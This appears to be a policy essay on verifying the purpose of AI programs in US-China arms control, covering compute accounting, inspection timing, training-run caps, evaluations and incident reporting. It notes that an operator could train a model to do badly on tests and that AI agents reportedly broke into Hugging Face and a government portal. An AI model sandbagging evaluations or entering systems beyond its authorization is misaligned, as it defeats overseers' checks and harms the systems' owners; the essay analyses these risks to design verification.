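An inspector of AI research would find the same methods harder to use. Relatively few activities are relevant to a nuclear explosive, so an organization that coordinates many of them is suspicious. Every large AI laboratory coordinates experiments, agents and chip purchases, so coordination alone would not be suspicious. To find anything comparable to the AMAD Plan, the inspector would need evidence of a project with an offensive task.

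### How quickly a commercial system could take on an offensive task

Two of the attributes Vaynman and Volpe use determine how much warning a rival would get: doctrine and deployment, and the speed of conversion. The Soviet Union planned for fast conversion. Alibek describes "mobilization capacities", factories that did other work in peacetime but could rapidly start making biological weapons if war seemed near. A commercial AI research system could serve the same function even if nobody had planned it.

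The table below shows how such a system might take on an offensive task. The durations are rough guesses, except for the fine-tuning time calculated earlier.

| Step | Time | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Give existing agents new instructions | Minutes | Nothing outside the prompts and logs |
| Fine-tune the model on exploits, using 64 chips | 6.5 hours | One more short training job |
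| Loosen the safeguards and approve new users | Hours | A change in the access policy |
| Test the system on a copy of the target | Weeks | Purchases of the target's equipment, a new isolated network |
| Train a military unit to use it | Months | Security clearances, new contracts, exercises |

The first three steps could take less than a day. If an inspector makes four visits a year at unpredictable times, the chance that one of them falls on that day is about 1 percent. Continuous monitoring would cover that day, but it would show a routine fine-tuning job. The last two steps are slower. If they take 60 days, there is about an even chance that at least one of the four visits falls in that period. But much of this work would take place in barracks and ministries, where an inspector of data centers has no right to go.

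A state could also do the slow steps early and call them defensive. A unit that protects the national grid has good reason to build a copy of the grid's control systems and practice attacking the copy. If the rival's grid uses the same equipment, this work also prepares the unit to attack that grid, and only the quick steps remain.

Advance notice makes the timing worse. The 1992 agreement gave hosts 24 hours' warning of a visit, which Kelly considers effectively no warning. That was probably true for a factory with fermenters and filling lines, but an AI operator could use those 24 hours to delete the fine-tuned model and restore the old instructions, leaving mainly the logs to worry about.

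Deployment should reveal more about purpose than research does. A model connected to the grid's repair system has a different use from one connected to an attack unit's servers. But military deployments are the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data center computations after about five years of serious effort, but they expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. A rival may first discover an offensive cyber tool in its own network.

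### When organizational evidence is good enough

One could object that this standard is too high, because governments seldom wait for proof of intentions. Bush and Thatcher confronted Gorbachev relying largely on one defector's account. In July 2015 the UN Security Council set terms for ending its earlier resolutions on Iran, five months before the IAEA finished its assessment. If a government learned that an attack unit was receiving an AI program's results, it would not need to know what every director intended before strengthening its own networks.

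The objection holds for many decisions. A 90 percent probability of an offensive purpose is enough to justify repairing software or assigning more intelligence officers, though a government might want more before it accused a rival publicly or left a treaty. But the probability in that example came from a delivery record, so the objection doesn't show that compute accounting can reveal purpose. Officials can also disagree about the same incomplete evidence. Kelly reports considerable disagreement over whether Russia's program was running, dormant or no longer able to mobilize, partly because people interpreted the visits in light of their politics and other intelligence.

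Organizational evidence is also evidence about the people now in charge. A successor can give the same organization new orders, which it may need very little time to carry out. Kelly doubted that any investigative procedure yet devised could determine whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. He was concerned that many of the directors who had taken part in the illegal work still held their posts.

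Iran's coordinated effort ended in 2003, but according to information given to the IAEA, the staff had fully recorded their work before cleaning or disposing of the equipment and workplaces. Besides records, a commercial AI program would leave its next leaders a working model, the agents that improved it and the chips to run them. Even if an inspector were right that the current directors want only to sell software, their successors could give the agents new instructions on their first day.

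## Writing a finding, and choosing rules that do not depend on purpose

People who never saw the evidence will act on the inspector's finding, and many will read only a summary. The inspector should therefore separate what the instruments recorded from his or her own conclusions, and state what nobody could conclude from the evidence.

Suppose the operator of the reference cluster says that it serves customers and does research to improve its products. It has handed over its ledger and sales records, and has let the inspector read 1,000 sampled jobs. An invented finding might read:

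> Our measurements show that the site holds 100,000 AI chips, and that over 100 days it used 240 gigawatt-hours of electricity and averaged 15 gigabits a second of traffic across its boundary. We infer with high confidence that the chips did between $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and that no undeclared training run exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP. We are also highly confident that paying customers accounted for about 30 percent of the chip-hours, so at least part of the program has an economic purpose. We infer with low confidence that research agents used about 20 percent of the chip-hours, because this figure relies on the operator's own labels and a sample of 1 percent of the jobs. Also with low confidence, we estimate a 17 percent chance that the program has an offensive purpose as well, compared with 20 percent before the inspection. The evidence does not show who else will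 use the results of the research, whether the site ran a small fine-tuning job for an attack, or what the directors will decide next year.

The 17 percent probability is the inspector's best estimate, and low confidence means that one good document could change that estimate a lot.

The inspector assumes that 60 percent of programs with an offensive purpose would show customer traffic and sales like these, compared with 75 percent of programs without one. Customer traffic lowers the estimated probability of an offensive purpose less than in the earlier example because the inspector now allows for the possibility that a company with customers might also work for a cyber command.

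### Two ways to misread the finding

The operator would like the summary to call the site commercial. Many drafts would seem to support this by saying that "the activity is consistent with commercial use". That is true, but it means only that a commercial program could have produced these readings, and a program that also had an offensive purpose could have produced the same ones. If the inspector wrote 100 findings like this one and the estimates were right, about 17 of the programs would have an offensive purpose.

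Iran's deputy foreign minister drew a similar unsupported conclusion after the IAEA's assessment. A safer sentence would be, "Nothing contradicts the operator's account, but probably nothing would contradict it even if the program also had an offensive purpose."

Officials who distrust the operator are more likely to make the opposite mistake and read 100,000 chips as a sign of hostility. Suppose 30 percent of programs with an offensive purpose and 25 percent of the others use clusters this large. If officials initially put the probability of an offensive purpose at 20 percent, the cluster's size alone would raise it only to 23 percent. A small cluster wouldn't be very reassuring either, since 64 chips are enough for the fine-tuning run described earlier.

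A large program could do more damage than a small one if its directors turned hostile, so a government may sensibly prepare more carefully for it without thinking an attack is more likely. Officials should describe this in the finding as a judgment about capability. If they report it as a judgment about intentions, their government may respond with a larger program of its own, which the other side can misread in the same way.

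### Rules that an inspector can check

A government that can't get a finding on purpose can still negotiate rules that don't require one. The table compares five of them.

| Rule | What the inspector measures | What reassures a rival | What the rival still has to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | The compute used by each run | It learns that a large new model is coming | What the model is for |
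| Cap or halt large training runs | The chip-hours that verified jobs don't explain | No model above the limit is coming | Existing models, fine-tuning and inference |
| Limit the pace of automated research | The compute that research agents use, or the test scores of successive models | It has more time to respond | A slow program can still be offensive |
| Require evaluations | What a particular model can do | It knows the skills and safeguards of that model | Who uses the model, and whether there is another version |
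| Report incidents | Events, such as an agent breaking into a foreign system | It quickly gets an explanation | Whether the explanation is true |

### Declaring large training runs

Daley describes a reference case in which the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance. Any run above a set amount of compute would violate the agreement unless the state had declared it and allowed monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare narrow reports on chip use with chip inventories, and could request access if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and its consequences.

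Both sides could keep developing AI under this agreement, so it is a weaker bargain than a cap. But it gives each side warning, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley calls training compute a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability.

How much warning a rival gets from an undeclared run depends on how fast the reports arrive. If the threshold is $T$, the cluster does $r$ FLOP a day and the secretariat needs $d$ days to notice the run, the time left before the run reaches the threshold is

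$$t = \frac{T}{r} - d$$

The reference cluster does about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a day, so it would take 29 days to reach a threshold of $10^{26}$. If the secretariat noticed after a week, the rival would have 22 days left. Monthly reports could arrive too late. A cluster with ten times as many chips would reach the threshold in under three days, so even weekly reports would be too slow. Daley also argues that a regime provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and graduated penalties such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

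An operator could also stay below the threshold. It might divide a run among several firms, which makes it harder to add up the compute and decide who is responsible. It might train more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given result halved each year, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today. Reasoning models can gain abilities by using more compute when they are run, with no new training run to declare.

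A rival worried about a run's purpose learns from the declaration when to start asking questions, but learns little about the purpose itself. "One run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, starting Monday" could describe training a model for customers or for a cyber command.

### Capping or halting large training runs

To verify a cap, the inspector has to show that no run exceeded it. Scher and Thiergart break this into three steps: locating the state's AI chips, ruling out the sites that couldn't support a large run, and checking what ran at the remaining sites.

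One proposal is to locate chips by following the supply chain, because it has few stages where chips could be diverted unnoticed, while a secret data center may be hard to find. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers in two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but if someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

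The last step is compute accounting. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP at 40 percent utilization takes 69 million of the reference cluster's 240 million chip-hours. If the inspector can verify 171 million chip-hours, too few remain for a violation.

Checking for a run above the cap is much easier than looking for a purpose. A 10 percent error in the accounting is 24 million chip-hours, which could hide thousands of offensive fine-tuning runs but not one run above the cap. Such a run would also be hard to mislabel. The ledger's row for experiments, at 72 million chip-hours, is just big enough to contain one. But a sample of jobs weighted by chip-hours would almost certainly include part of it, and its steady rhythm would not fit a row of short trials.

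The argument has to cover all of a state's clusters together. Twenty clusters of this size with 4 million unexplained chip-hours each would have 80 million in total, enough for a violation if their operators trained one model together. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread out its training like this, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

They also propose fitting existing chips with a secure processor that can save snapshots of each chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. Opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. They thought one version might take less than two years to design and test, but judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. Greater access, such as physical inspections, could often substitute for the missing technology.

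Even a numerical rule leaves room for political argument. Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of the ban used this to argue against it. How well the method worked depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favored a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out.

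The same could happen with utilization. If an official assumes that a cheater would reach 90 percent utilization, the forbidden run needs only 31 million chip-hours, so the inspector has to verify 209 million instead of 171 million. Almost nobody trains that efficiently, but the official can always say that a determined state might.

A complete shutdown would be the simplest rule to verify, since a power meter shows whether the chips are off, but it would also end the customer service. A halt that covers only large training runs avoids this, but it leaves the operator with its finished models and the chips to run them. The rival still doesn't know how the operator is using its existing models, even though it knows that no larger one is coming.

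### Limiting the pace of automated research

A limit on pace would let research continue but prevent AI from speeding it up beyond an agreed rate. Negotiators would first have to decide what to measure.

They could limit the compute that research agents use, for example to the 48 million chip-hours in the ledger. An inspector can partly check this number, but it is a poor measure of progress. If better software halved the compute per token, the agents could do twice as much work within the limit. An operator could also set up a subsidiary to buy the agents' tokens, which would move the tokens into the customer row, and the meters would show inference in both cases.

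Measuring results avoids some of this. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might test each other's models to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. An inspector could give each new model the same set of research tasks and see how much better it does than the last one. But the operator could hold back its best model or train it to do badly on the tests.

If the limit worked, a rival would have more time to respond to whatever the research produced. That could help even if the research was for attack, because software makers would have longer to find and repair the flaws it was meant to exploit. But the limit wouldn't reveal the research's purpose, and an offensive project could still use all the progress the limit allowed.

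### Testing models before use

Mandatory evaluations target danger more directly, because the inspector measures what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the inspector is testing the right model, preventing either side from stealing secrets during the test, and ensuring that the test measures what it claims to. Confidential computing could help with the first two. The third is a scientific problem, and they considered the science of evaluation to be at an early stage.

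Evaluations are also among the few rules with some support in both Washington and Beijing. Before the November 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Gilad Abiri argues in a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

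But tying the rule to release would leave a large gap. A cyber command doesn't release its models, and a company can use a model internally for months, for instance to do research, before releasing it. To cover these cases, negotiators would have to require the test when training ends or before a model's first use anywhere.

A test result applies only to the version tested, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and it doesn't show who will use the model.

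### Reporting incidents

Incident notification is the least demanding of the five rules, since each side only has to tell the other when something goes wrong. It is useful because an accident can look like an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a university security studies center in Beijing, warns that governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

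The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident of this kind, and Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. If agents like these had entered Chinese systems, it isn't clear how the US government could have convinced the Chinese government that it wasn't under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, describes this as a problem for both governments.

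Prompt notice would help a rival tell an accident from an attack. Suppose, with invented rates, that 90 percent of operators report an accident within a day, and 30 percent of attackers send a false report as cover. If the rival considers an accident and an attack equally likely, a prompt report lowers the probability of an attack to 25 percent, and silence raises it to 88 percent. Silence is more informative than a report because an attacker can easily send a false report, but an honest operator has little reason to say nothing.

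The rule works only if the trigger doesn't depend on intent. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggests unauthorized access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger. An investigator can establish that from server logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. An investigator can observe the harm but not whether it was accidental, so a state that had to report only accidents could leave out an incident by denying that it was an accident. It would be safer to require states to report every AI intrusion that causes such harm, and argue about the reason afterward.

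Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, since a ministry can only pass on incidents it knows about. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists other details to settle, including the deadline, the information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report.

### Does limiting capability make purpose unimportant?

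Supporters of capability limits can argue that inspectors should check whether anyone can build a dangerous model, rather than whether anyone intends to. If nobody can build one, intentions don't matter. Directors can change their intentions much faster than they can assemble 100,000 chips. A cap also applies to whoever replaces them.

The argument is strongest when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Scher and Thiergart write for a world where governments fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A system that escapes its developers' control would be just as dangerous if they had only meant to sell software. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a correct finding about OpenAI's purpose would not have predicted the attack. Some politicians already want limits of this kind. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has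 called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

One objection critics raise to rules that ignore purpose is that they also hold back the people who protect everyone else. A ministry that wants a better model to repair its power grid faces the same cap as a cyber command that wants to attack one. The cap may hurt the ministry more, because the ministry has more flaws to find. Bessent makes a national version of this argument in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He calls American laboratories' technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

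The other objection is that a permitted program can still become offensive. The fine-tuning run on exploits would be far below a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so an operator could pass every inspection and hand the resulting model to an attack unit the same week.

Both objections are sound, but fixing one makes the other worse. Lowering the limit far enough to catch the fine-tuning run would also catch many hospitals, universities and small companies, while raising it to spare defensive work would leave more room for offensive work. An exemption for defensive programs would require the inspector to determine purpose, and every program would claim to be defensive. Negotiators could instead base the exemption on conduct that an inspector can see. For example, a program might get extra compute if it reported all the flaws it found to the software's makers within 30 days. The inspector would still have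 to check whether the program had withheld any flaws.

The disagreement depends largely on how much of the danger requires scale. If the worst outcomes need the largest models, a cap addresses them whatever anyone intends, and the burden on civilian work may be worth accepting. A cap does little to prevent a serious attack if a small model adapted from an existing one is enough to carry it out. The critics seem to be right about narrow cyber tools, which is a reason to add other measures, such as better repairs and incident reports. It doesn't weaken the case for a cap against dangers that do need scale.

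### What governments and companies have agreed

The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses internally before release, which would help close the gap in pre-release testing. They could also watch the research over time instead of reconstructing it from logs. But these are promises by two American companies, and China would have no obvious reason to trust evaluators it had no part in choosing. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment also suggest that evaluators may see much more than they can publish.

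The US and Chinese governments have agreed on less. They held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

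A new attempt by the United States and China began in September 2026. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the American name for the talks is the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would also set up a channel for incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. They planned to meet again by November.

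Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This rule also doesn't depend on purpose, since a person can approve an attack as easily as a defense, but it is very hard to check. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

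Trump also said that he and Xi both saw minimal safeguards as positive. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when a reporter asked what those safeguards would be, Trump answered that they had not discussed definitions. The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN.

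Data center inspections are much further off. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". In Daley's reference case, a state that expects its lead to become a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival, so the agreement is plausible only if neither side expects that. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chan, of the Brookings Institution, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

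Governments could still test the instruments before they agree on a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that might begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. In one such exercise, a company could hide a training run in its own cluster and invite engineers to look for it. The engineers would record how long they took to find it and what else they learned about the company.
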